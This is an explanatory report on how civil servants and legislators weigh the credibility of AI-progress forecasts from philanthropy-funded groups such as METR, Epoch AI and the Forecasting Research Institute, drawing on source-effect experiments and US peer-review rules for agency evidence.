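# How Officials Judge the Credibility of Philanthropy-Funded AI Forecasts

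## The groups, their forecasts and the officials who use them

A handful of small organisations outside government and the AI companies produce much of the public evidence on how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing. They compare AI models with people on timed tasks, count chips and data centres, survey experts and write future scenarios. This report calls them all "forecasting groups", although some measure more than they predict. Civil servants, regulators and legislators use this work, and they have to decide how far to trust it without some of the signals they would normally rely on. Much of it is not published in peer-reviewed journals, and philanthropic donors fund most of it. Some of those donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how money and time can do the most good.

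Records of officials weighing AI forecasts are rare. Written rules about evidence are easier to find, and opinions about what officials should do are easier still.

### The groups

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered data on hundreds of machine-learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. It had 13 staff in 2022, the year it was formally founded, according to its *2022 impact report*; *Epoch AI*, an entry on the recruitment site Built In, lists 30. Its main products are public databases of the computing power, chips, data centres and money that go into AI, and FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) in advanced mathematics.

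METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and it took its current name in 2023, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. METR lists 33 technical and operations staff, not counting leadership and policy. Its best-known product is the "time horizon", a measure of the length of tasks an AI model can complete.

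The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started with a core team of six, including Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified "superforecasters", people who make unusually accurate predictions. Scene Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* dates the first notice of FRI to December 2022. Its main AI product is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) set out to collect monthly forecasts from 339 experts.

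Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project in October 2024, according to the *AI Futures Project* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The project lists seven staff. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI might match and then overtake people.

Metaculus, the oldest of the five, is a website that combines predictions from its users. Two astrophysicists and a data scientist started it in November 2015, according to the EA Forum. Metaculus reports over 1.9 million predictions on more than 10,000 questions, about half of which have resolved, meaning that the answer is known.

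These groups use and contribute to one another's work. FRI asks its panel to predict METR's measurements. METR (2025) published the key results of a survey of experts and superforecasters, and FRI published the full write-up. Epoch displays time horizons taken directly from METR and has helped METR build a software benchmark. An official who sees the same number in three places may therefore be seeing the result of a single experiment.

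### Four kinds of output

METR's time horizon is a **measurement**. METR first times skilled people on a set of software tasks. It then runs each AI model about eight times on every task and fits a curve to the results, in the procedure that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out. The curve gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person a time t:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·log t)))

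Here a reflects the model's general ability and b reflects how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p equals one half, so log t = a/b. The 80% horizon is shorter because the model has to be more reliable. A two-hour 50% horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks of the kind METR chose that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model worked for two hours or that it can stand in for an employee for that long.

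In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

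Even when measured accurately, strong scores on tasks that a computer can mark are weak evidence about tasks that call for judgement. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer and more open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

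A **trend extrapolation** extends the trend in a set of measurements into the future. Readers confuse measurements with extrapolations because the two often appear in the same document. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They then extrapolated that, if the results carry over to real software work, AI systems will within five years be able to automate many tasks that take a person a month.

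The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, or about six and a half doublings from 110 minutes. At seven months per doubling, that takes a little under four years. At four months, the figure that Newsroom America gives for METR's plot, it takes a little over two. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly warns that fitting the trend to 2024 and 2025 data alone brings its own forecast for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years. So an official has to ask why the forecaster chose a particular period of data and what could change the trend.

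The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, accepts that METR measures benchmark performance but argues that extrapolations from it badly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. He points to data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, he writes, the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply if extended. His evidence is a serious objection to the extrapolations but a much weaker one to METR's measurements. It also rests on figures that the companies chose to release.

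An **elicited probability** is a number that somebody gives when asked. In spring 2026 FRI asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the economically useful tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. An outsider can check who answered, how accurate such people have been before, and exactly what the question was, but nobody can rerun the forecast like an experiment.

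An earlier LEAP report shows why the last of these matters. It put the average expert's chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 at 23%. The pseudonymous blogger titotal showed that FRI had asked experts to forecast what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" when they looked back in 2030. A footnote in the report described a third question, the probability that the panel would choose "rapid". Even someone who reasons perfectly can give quite different answers to these questions. In titotal's example, a person puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. That person should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

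FRI corrected the wording. It also defended the design, reasonably arguing that a vote in 2030 would give it something to score forecasters against, whereas people might never agree on whether progress was "rapid". The mistake affected only one question out of 18, but at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread that question, and correcting the text afterward can't show how the others understood it.

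The last type is the **scenario**, a step-by-step story of how events could unfold. In a funding proposal, Manifund's *AI Futures Project*, the group considered adding an ending with longer timelines to *AI 2027* to make clear that it was not confident of AGI by 2027 or soon after. The date in the title makes it natural to read the scenario as a prediction for that year. A long, detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, because each added detail is another thing that has to happen, so officials learn little from marking the whole story right or wrong. It makes more sense to ask whether each step could lead to the next, which steps the conclusion depends on, and how likely the writers think it is. A scenario may also be a proposal, which nobody can refute by showing that it did not come true. The group's *AI 2040: Plan A* illustrates its recommendation to US policymakers, which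 Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a delay of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040.

### Peer review, preprints and grants

In peer review, independent specialists assess a study before a journal or conference accepts it. They look for errors, missing evidence and claims that go beyond the data, but they seldom repeat the study. Computer scientists publish much of their best research at conferences, so a conference paper in this field can be equivalent to a journal article. A preprint is a paper made public before, or without, peer review.

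A paper's peer-review status can change after it is first posted. Kwa and colleagues posted their time-horizon study as a preprint in March 2025, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted it for its main track that year, and they revised the preprint in February 2026. It is now wrong to call the study "not peer-reviewed", though that was correct in the spring of 2025. The description is still correct for many of the blog posts, data pages and survey summaries that these groups publish.

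They have good reason not to wait. Nearly nine months passed between that preprint and the conference. The quantity in question would have more than doubled in that time if its doubling time were seven months, and grown almost fivefold if it were four. Epoch lists speed among its commitments and says it keeps up by getting early feedback. METR's stated aim is early warning, and a late warning would defeat that aim. FRI surveys its panel every month, and a journal could easily take longer over one round than FRI takes over several. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* says the tenth round ran between 16 June and 7 July 2026. Haste can let through mistakes like the LEAP wording error, though that one was subtle enough that referees might have missed it too.

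Most of the money comes as grants, in which a foundation or wealthy individual funds a group for a broad purpose and doesn't receive a product in return, as it would from a contractor. For example, Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommended $1,071,000 over two years for FRI's expert panel under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. A grant usually leaves researchers freer than a contract does, but the donor still decides which groups get the money they need to exist.

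"Philanthropy-funded" is only a rough label. METR has a paid technical-assistance contract with the European AI Office, the European Union's AI regulator, and names Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters. Epoch AI has done paid work for government bodies and AI companies. Metaculus hires out its forecasters and is not a charity. Since 2022 it has been a public benefit corporation, a company with public duties written into its charter (Metaculus, 2022).

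Effective altruism is a source of both money and people for AI forecasting. The movement formed in the late 2000s and early 2010s around the idea that donors should compare charities by how much good they do, according to an explainer by the news agency AFP in The Standard. Its three main causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and catastrophes that threaten the whole world, and its concern with AI grew out of the third. The movement is now a political target in Washington. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, rejects the idea that it is simply an AI safety movement. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he says that global health and development has long received much more of the money.

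### The officials

There is evidence that officials encounter this work. The Virginia Department of Health took part in a Metaculus tournament on COVID-19, the British science department has consulted Epoch, and Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios. These examples show access and, in some cases, willingness to pay, but not what checks anyone made first. What officials need from a forecast and how a bad one could harm them have to be inferred from their jobs.

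A civil servant drafting an impact assessment, which estimates what a proposed rule would cost and achieve, needs figures with a range and a source that the finance ministry will accept. Epoch's databases suit this well. The danger is that the civil servant enters an extrapolation in a spreadsheet as if it were data. If they assume that AI will be able to do month-long tasks in two years and it takes four, the assessment will put the costs and benefits in the wrong years, and ministers will base their choice on a false comparison. A later review can often correct the error.

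A number written into law is harder to correct. A regulator may, for instance, set a compute threshold so that certain duties fall only on developers who train models with more than a given amount of computing power. A threshold set too low burdens firms that pose little risk, and one set too high misses the firms the rule was meant to cover. Even a well-chosen threshold becomes outdated as computing power grows. Epoch says that it might estimate how many developers a threshold would cover, and point out that the threshold must rise if the rule is to stay narrow, but that it does not recommend policies. The regulator therefore needs both the measurement and the extrapolation, and needs to be able to tell them apart.

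Intelligence analysts' job is to warn, so the early dates in a forecast matter more to them than the central one. The median expert in FRI's survey gave 2050 as the central year for AGI, but also a 25% chance of 2039 or sooner, on the condition that AGI arrives this century. An analyst who reports only 2050 could leave a government unprepared, but people will stop reading the warnings if the analyst treats every scenario as imminent.

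A legislator preparing for a hearing has the least time and usually works from a page of notes written by a staff member. In its funding proposal, the AI Futures Project planned to keep accepting requests to meet with members of Congress, so some legislators may hear the argument directly from the group, but the rest will get a headline figure. If an aide had copied the 23% from the first version of the LEAP report, the legislator would have put into the public record a probability that FRI had never asked the experts to give, and a hostile witness could have used the error to dismiss the rest of the notes.

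## How a source's name changes officials' judgement

An official usually knows who produced a report before reading it. A source effect occurs when the producer's name changes how credible the text seems. Researchers can measure this effect by giving officials the same text under different names, so any difference in their responses must come from the name. The main experiments used studies of wages, tourism and road safety, so their results apply to AI forecasts only by analogy.

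### Relabelled studies in Canada

In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2017), Carey Doberstein, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, tested how a source's name affects the judgement of policy analysts in the province's government. The analysts read summaries of research by academics, think tanks and advocacy groups on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets couples share income to reduce their tax. They rated each text on a four-step scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all". Half of them saw the true authors, while the other half saw the same texts with the authors switched at random.

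A text from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had the lowest average rating of all the minimum-wage texts when analysts saw its real source. Doberstein writes in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* that the odds of analysts choosing a higher credibility category rose by nearly 300% when they believed University of Toronto academics had written it. A paper by Toronto economists scored very well under their own names, but the odds of a higher rating fell by 68% when he attributed it to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives (CCPA), a left-of-centre think tank.

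These figures describe changes in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 300% increase multiplies the odds by four. Suppose that 30% of analysts would call the Fraser report at least somewhat credible under its own name. The odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying them by four gives 1.71, which means that 63% of analysts would find the report credible, about twice as many as before. Similarly, if 80% of analysts found a text credible, a 68% fall in the odds would reduce that share to 56%. The starting percentages are invented, but they show that the effect can be large even though the number of analysts convinced doesn't quadruple.

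Officials marked down the CCPA almost as much as the Fraser Institute, whereas a left-leaning civil service would have marked down mainly the Fraser Institute. Partisanship is therefore an unlikely explanation, though strong partisans on both sides could produce the same averages. The overall ranking suggests that officials prefer certain types of institution, with academics first, then think tanks, then advocacy groups such as the Canadian Labour Congress.

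Doberstein repeated the experiment in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland. Including the original experiment, 701 analysts from four provincial governments took part, according to his conference paper, *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016). The replication, *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), confirmed the original findings, including that analysts give much less credence to sources they see as more ideological.

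This last result matters most for the forecasting groups, because it is unclear how officials would classify them. Doberstein acknowledges that a handful of think tanks have no obvious ideological bent, and officials might see a group that publishes chip counts as one of these. If they instead see it as the research arm of a movement, the Canadian results suggest that they will trust the same chip counts less. A political attack on the group could lower trust in this way even among people who never look into the charge.

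### Political alignment in Spain

*Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) measured whether local politicians in Spain followed evidence-based advice, rather than how they rated a text. In an earlier randomised trial, small improvements to a town's Wikipedia page, such as adding photographs and details of local festivals, had raised overnight stays by 9%. The advice was nearly free to follow, and about 95% of the local officials who answered a later survey considered it politically neutral. Any difference in how mayors responded to different senders was therefore unlikely to reflect their views on the policy itself.

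The researchers randomly divided 5,678 municipalities into six groups of about 950. One group received nothing. Two received a policy brief from a think tank, which shared the local government's politics in one group and opposed them in the other. The think tanks were FAES, chaired by the conservative former prime minister José María Aznar, and the progressive Fundación Alternativas. Two more groups received a newspaper article, one from a paper on the local government's side and the other from a paper on the opposing side. The newspapers were *El Mundo* on the right and *elDiario.es* on the left. The sixth group received the brief on the letterhead of a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), which Spanish mayors were unlikely to associate with either side. The three briefs had identical text, and so did the two articles.

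Every email came from the same small tourism institute, so recipients learned who stood behind the evidence only after opening the email. Coders who didn't know which group each town was in searched the Wikipedia pages for the recommended edits made between May and December 2022. In the group that received no email, 2.55% of towns had these edits, and the table gives the change from that figure. The 95% interval, calculated from the researchers' standard errors, is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the emails had no effect.

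| Who presented the evidence | Change in adoption (percentage points) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank or newspaper on the same side | +1.67 | +0.20 to +3.14 | 0.03 |
| Think tank or newspaper on the opposite side | +0.30 | −0.97 to +1.57 | 0.64 |
| LSE professor | +0.94 | −0.75 to +2.63 | 0.28 |

The trial is known for a 65% rise, which is an increase of 1.67 percentage points on a base of 2.55%. In a group of 950 towns, that means about 24 would have made the edits anyway and about 16 more did so after hearing from a friendly source. *Ideological alignment and evidence-based policy adoption* (2026), the version published in the *American Economic Review* in July 2026, has the same figure in its abstract. Nearly 96% of the towns that heard from a friendly source did not make the edits. Before the results came out, 84 academics had predicted on average that 34% of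 those towns would make them.

*Informer ideology matters*, a summary for general readers, says that information from the opposite side has no effect. The data cannot establish that, because the interval runs up to 1.57 points, an increase of about 60%. The finding that aligned senders did better than opposed ones is better supported (p = 0.02).

The LSE result is harder to interpret. The LSE brief's estimated effect is a little over half that of a brief from a friendly source, but it doesn't differ significantly from the effect of the friendly source, the hostile one or no email. The LSE brief also seemed to work well in towns run by the left and hardly at all in towns run by the right, though so few towns made the edits that this split may be chance. If it is real, some mayors don't see the LSE as neutral.

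Recipients opened the emails and clicked on the links at about the same rate whoever had signed the evidence, so mayors did not simply refuse to read the other side. Someone clicked on a link in only about 12% of municipalities, so most recipients who opened the message saw only a logo, a line describing the institution and a few sentences of findings, which is roughly what a legislator gets from a page of briefing notes.

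García-Hombrados and colleagues also tested whether a source's name affects beliefs. In 2023 they told local officials about a study in the journal *Science* which found that road signs displaying the number of traffic deaths cause more crashes. Most of the officials had expected the signs to help. When a think tank from the opposite side presented the study, 50% believed it, compared with 68% for a think tank from their own side and 70% for the LSE. The presenter made this difference even though all the officials saw that the study came from a leading journal.

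So the LSE convinced people as well as a political ally did, but it may have led fewer of them to act. The comparison is loose because the two experiments involved different policies and different actions (editing a web page and taking down a sign). It is still a reason for caution about Doberstein's ratings, since an official can find a report credible and not act on it.

### Whether officials act on research at all

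A source's name matters little unless officials use research. The best evidence that they do comes from Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the country's National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan body that trains and represents local governments, for *How Research Affects Policy* (2021).

In one experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, could give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. They gave up more tickets for studies with large samples, and those studies changed their beliefs more. About a quarter of the officials did not change their beliefs at all.

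In the other experiment, the researchers invited randomly selected mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality was using such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%.

These results come from sessions where the source's credibility was not in doubt. A trusted association hosted them, and the researchers came from Columbia, Harvard and a leading Brazilian university. Hjort and colleagues say officials might respond differently if the same findings came from a local think tank or a newspaper, but they leave the question open.

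Less encouragingly, an American experiment suggests that officials give much more weight to the size of a programme's effect than to the strength of the evidence for it. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, showed 1,713 local government employees pairs of invented programme evaluations and asked which programmes they would recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of each evaluation, such as its cost, its method and the size of its result. Employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. They were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend a programme evaluated by a randomised experiment, the strongest method on offer, than one evaluated by a focus group, a difference that could easily be chance. Raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 made a recommendation 3.2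 points more likely.

The Brazilian mayors seem to have cared more about sample size. They saw only two facts about each study, so sample size was harder to overlook. However, Spohn and colleagues found in pilot tests that the length of their own tables made no consistent difference. The American sample is also weak, because only 0.7% of the people who received the survey answered it, and over 70% of those who did were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

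Spohn and colleagues found something similar to a source effect, although they did not vary who had produced the evaluations. Participants judged an evaluation to be more rigorous, by a third of a standard deviation, when its result was large, even though its method was the same. They were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a highly effective programme when they saw the result as a percentage change rather than a change in percentage points. For a forecasting group, this means that "doubling every seven months" may impress an official more than the underlying table of minutes. The effect of large results on perceived rigour may not carry over to AI forecasts, because a large effect is good news about a programme, while a dramatic forecast about AI may seem alarmist.

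### When a name is a fair guide

Doberstein told his university's news service that many public servants take shortcuts and give academics "a free pass" (UBC Okanagan News, *Do think-tanks matter?*, 2016). His experiment shows that they use a source's name to judge credibility, but not that they are wrong to, because a sensible reader with a short excerpt and no time would do the same.

An invented example shows why. Suppose an analyst believes, from experience, that 80% of university reports on a subject are sound but only 40% of think-tank reports are. The analyst skims a summary. Nine in ten sound reports survive a skim, but so do six in ten unsound ones, since a summary hides most mistakes. If the report survives, the chance that it is sound is

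university: (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 86%

think tank: (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 50%

The analyst has read both texts the same way and has good reason to trust one far more. Suppose the analyst also has the data and a free week, and only one unsound report in twenty would pass a closer check. The figures become 99% and 92%. The gap shrinks from 36 points to about six because the analyst now has better evidence than the name.

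A name is therefore a fair guide when the reader cannot check the work and the institution has a record on similar work. Officials often lack such a record for forecasting groups, most of which are only a few years old. A civil servant who has never heard of Epoch AI or METR will probably place them in the nearest familiar category. If that category is "think tank", the group inherits a reputation that other organisations earned by publishing reports that always agreed with their politics. Doberstein considers most think-tank reports to be advocacy and thinks analysts are prudent to treat them that way, but it makes much less sense to treat a database of data centres as advocacy.

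Even an accurate opinion of a group can mislead officials when the group produces several kinds of work. METR publishes both timed tests of AI models and extrapolations from those tests under its name, and the extrapolations are much more open to objections such as Naam's. An official who gives METR a single credibility rating will trust the extrapolations too much or the tests too little.

This shortcut can also lead officials to trust a source too much. Doberstein points out that academics have biases of their own and sometimes leave contradictory or null results unpublished. An official can tell from a professor's name on a forecast that the author can do research, but that doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting, and the name gives little indication of whether the author has ever made an accurate forecast.

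Giving a sceptical official more evidence may not help. The Living Library's *The role of evidence in politics* summarises an experiment which found that politicians' prior attitudes affected how they interpreted information, and that the effect grew when they received more of it. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of this among Brazilian officials, though on a subject that probably divided them less. A simpler remedy is to copy Doberstein's method. A colleague can remove the name from a forecast so that the official reads the methods and writes down a judgement before seeing who wrote it. If the official's judgement then changes a lot, there should be a reason, such as the source's poor record or an undisclosed interest.

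### From wages and tourism to AI forecasts

The Canadian results apply best to civil servants who rate reports as part of their job, though imperfectly even to them. Left and right have long argued over the minimum wage, and analysts knew which side the Fraser Institute was on. AI forecasts don't yet divide people as clearly, and the forecasting groups aren't tied to a party. Officials could therefore penalise these groups less for seeming ideological, or penalise them for a different label, such as effective altruism, which Doberstein didn't test.

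In Spain, the emails explicitly called FAES "conservative" and Fundación Alternativas "progressive", so recipients could see each institution's political leaning without knowing anything else about it. An official who receives a METR chart gets no such label unless a news report or a hostile colleague has supplied one, which is a reason to expect a weaker effect. But the effect might also be stronger, because García-Hombrados and colleagues chose a policy that hardly anyone found political. They suspect that the sender's ideology would matter more if people also disagreed about the evidence itself, as they do with AI forecasts.

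Forecasts are also harder to check than the studies in these experiments because they concern things that haven't happened. An analyst who doubts a minimum-wage study can look for other studies of past increases, but can't yet compare a forecast of AI's abilities in 2030 with the outcome. As in the invented example, a reasonable person relies more on the name when the work is harder to check. The source effect should therefore be stronger for a scenario such as *AI 2027* than for a measurement that an outsider can recompute, as Fithian did with METR's.

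None of these experiments tested directly whether officials judge the same forecast differently when it is attributed to a forecasting group, a university, a government agency or an AI company. Such a test would record what officials wrote in their advice as well as how they rated the forecast. The experiments do give officials a reason to pay attention to how a forecast reached them. The Spanish think tanks and newspapers only passed on the Wikipedia research, but mayors still responded differently depending on which of them did so. A METR figure may also gain or lose credibility when it is repeated in a newspaper column or a party colleague's speech, although the measurement is the same.

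## Peer review and the written rules on outside research

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that was setting up an AI Safety Institute. NIST planned to pay outside groups for AI safety research, and the lawmakers doubted that the research would be good enough. Their letter was about AI safety research in general, but a critic could make most of the same complaints about AI forecasts.

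The lawmakers wrote that findings in the field are "often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from revising work in response to expert criticism, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They added that researchers disagree about basic definitions and that good tests of an AI system's trustworthiness could take years to develop. In passages quoted by the news story *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, they also accused outside groups of hiding behind secrecy and failing to give evidence for their claims.

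Peer review would address only some of these complaints. Referees can insist on evidence and ask for revisions, but they cannot settle what a whole field means by its terms. If they belong to the same small community as the authors, their approval also does little to reduce self-reference.

The lawmakers also objected to how NIST was choosing its partners. A committee spokesperson said NIST told staff on 2 November that it intended to fund two outside groups, without any apparent competition, and then failed to mention the plan at a public listening session and a congressional briefing. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions.

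In a footnote, the lawmakers cited a report by RAND, a large American think tank, on the biosecurity risks of advanced AI models as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. In another version of the news story, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), RAND spokeswoman Erin Dick said that the committee had misrepresented the report, and that the report had gone through the same quality checks as every RAND report, including peer review.

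In academic peer review, an editor with no stake in the study picks the referees and can refuse to publish. A think tank that reviews its own reports may choose equally good referees, but it wants to publish the report. An official can't tell from the words "peer reviewed" which kind of review took place. It would be more useful to know who chose the reviewers, what they had to assess and what the authors changed as a result.

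### When a US agency needs peer review

In their letter, the lawmakers asked NIST to hold its grantees to the same standards as other federally funded research. Those standards require less peer review than a reader might expect.

The written rules start with the Information Quality Act of 2000. In it, Congress told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees spending and regulation, to write guidelines on the quality of the information that federal agencies give the public. Each agency then had to write its own guidelines and let affected people ask for corrections. OMB explains these requirements in *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023), a set of answers to agencies' questions. The Act covers much of what agencies publish but doesn't require peer review for all of it.

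The Office of Management and Budget's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) requires peer review when an agency disseminates "influential scientific information", which means information likely to have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions. Scientific information includes data, models and analyses from the social sciences as well as engineering, so a trend in AI capabilities or a survey of experts would qualify as scientific information. The definition excludes statements that the agency clearly presents as someone's opinion.

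OMB's 2003 draft would have covered any scientific or technical study that regulators might use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*. The final version doesn't directly cover studies by companies, universities or non-profit groups. METR can therefore publish without review, and agency staff can read and discuss its work internally. The duty to conduct peer review arises when an agency adopts an influential METR finding as its own.

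Even a government-funded scientist can publish without triggering the bulletin, as long as the work doesn't represent an agency's views. The work should carry a disclaimer saying so. A group that won one of NIST's grants could therefore have released its findings as a preprint. NIST would have needed peer review only if it had then published influential findings as its own.

Much therefore depends on what counts as "influential". In *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act*, a memo he wrote as OMB's acting director, Vought (2019) told agencies that information is influential if it is a principal basis for a decision, so that officials would find it hard to reach the same decision without it. Information isn't influential just because the decision is important.

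To illustrate the test, suppose a rule would cost $100 million a year for five years and bring benefits of $200 million a year once AI can do tasks that take a person a month. If METR's 110-minute time horizon doubles every seven months, the benefits begin after about 3.8 years and total about $250 million over the five years, half the total cost. If it doubles every four months, they begin after about 2.1 years and total about $570 million, which is more than the rule costs. The doubling time is clearly influential here because it determines whether the benefits exceed the costs. If the rule cost only $20 million a year, the benefits would exceed the costs in both cases. The exact doubling time would then matter much less, but the agency would still be relying on the trend to continue.

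Once the duty applies, the agency has a lot of freedom in how to meet it, and can ask a few experts for written comments or convene a panel. The reviewers must have the right expertise and must not have helped produce the work, and the agency must check them for conflicts of interest. It must also publish their names and a report of their findings. Reviewers can assess how uncertain a forecast is, but the agency must leave policy decisions, such as how much uncertainty to accept, to officials.

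A "scientific assessment" pulls together a body of evidence and often uses judgement to fill the gaps. The requirements are stricter for an assessment that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, or that is novel, controversial or precedent-setting. The agency then has to publish the instructions it gave the reviewers and answer their report in writing, and it can almost never use its own scientists as reviewers. METR's figure alone is only an input, but if an agency combined METR's measurements, Epoch's data and FRI's survey into a judgement about AI progress, that would be a scientific assessment, and almost certainly a controversial one.

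An agency doesn't have to repeat an adequate review. To decide whether an earlier review was adequate, it has to consider how new and complex the science is, how much the decision depends on it and how thorough the review was. Agencies can generally presume that the main findings of official National Academy of Sciences reports have been adequately reviewed. The Office of Management and Budget also presumes that work is objective if it has passed formal, independent, external peer review. An agency may rely on another agency's review only if that review dealt with the issues that matter for the new use, and the agency relying on it has to write down why it thinks so.

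It makes sense to apply that last condition to conference papers too. Referees judge whether a paper is a sound contribution to their field. They could rightly accept a paper on the past growth of time horizons without believing that anyone should use the trend in a five-year cost estimate.

Agencies can still use work that nobody has reviewed. It can inform staff internally, or appear in a published document without being influential. The agency can also commission the missing review. The head of an agency can waive or postpone the requirement for a compelling reason, and the bulletin exempts some national security information and urgent health and safety findings. Opponents cannot sue under the bulletin, because OMB wrote it as a rule of internal management that creates no enforceable rights. Executive Order 12866, which governs rulemaking, directs agencies to use the best information they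 can reasonably obtain, which may well be a preprint in a field as young as AI forecasting.

Vought's memo also requires an agency that builds influential information on non-government sources to tell the public enough about the data and analysis for others to reproduce its conclusions. NIST, which later received the House letter, committed to following the memo (NIST 2019). Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told E&E News that the memo did not stop agencies from using studies that can't be reproduced.

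OMB's later guidance largely supports him. Agencies may use published, peer-reviewed research even when they can't release the underlying data, although they should check the results especially carefully. That permission is for peer-reviewed work, so an unreviewed forecast based on private data is in the weakest position.

### The "Gold Standard Science" order

Executive Order 14303, which President Trump signed in May 2025, says federal decisions should draw on the most credible, reliable and impartial scientific evidence available (Federal Register, 2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) says such science should be, among other things, reproducible, transparent, falsifiable, clear about errors and uncertainties, sceptical of its assumptions, and "subject to unbiased peer review". Agencies must make their contractors follow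 the same policies, according to the law firm Carlton Fields, but the order doesn't apply to the non-scientific parts of a decision. AERA's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Gold Standard Science"* reports that the order also requires agencies to publish data, models and analyses.

METR's timed tests would score well on this list. FRI's survey is clear about uncertainty but harder to reproduce, and *AI 2027* would score poorly on falsifiability.

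The order is less clear about unreviewed work. A strict official could treat the list as a set of conditions and reject every preprint, while a more lenient one could point out that the policy calls for the best evidence "available", which may not have been reviewed. The list also has no equivalent of the word "influential", so officials can't use it to decide when evidence is too minor to need referees. Nor does it include a way to judge whether a review was unbiased.

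The order still mattered in 2026. The House Science Committee (2026) prepared a July hearing at which members would ask how the science budget reflected "the principles of Gold Standard Science". But the administration also sought more political control over research. Taylor reports in *White House seeks broad authority over federal grants* that OMB proposed in May that political appointees review all discretionary grants before agencies issue them, using their own judgement and not routinely deferring to others' recommendations. The proposal covers who gets money, not which evidence an agency may cite, but a forecasting group that applied for a federal grant could face both demands for unbiased peer review of its science and a political review of its application.

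### British and European guidance

Guidance for British and European officials deals more with how they check evidence than with where it was published. The Aqua Book, which the British Treasury first issued in 2015, covers analysis that government bodies use to make decisions. It calls for checks in proportion to the risk, so a model behind a large spending decision needs much more scrutiny than a rough estimate for a meeting. It also makes particular people responsible for the quality of the analysis.

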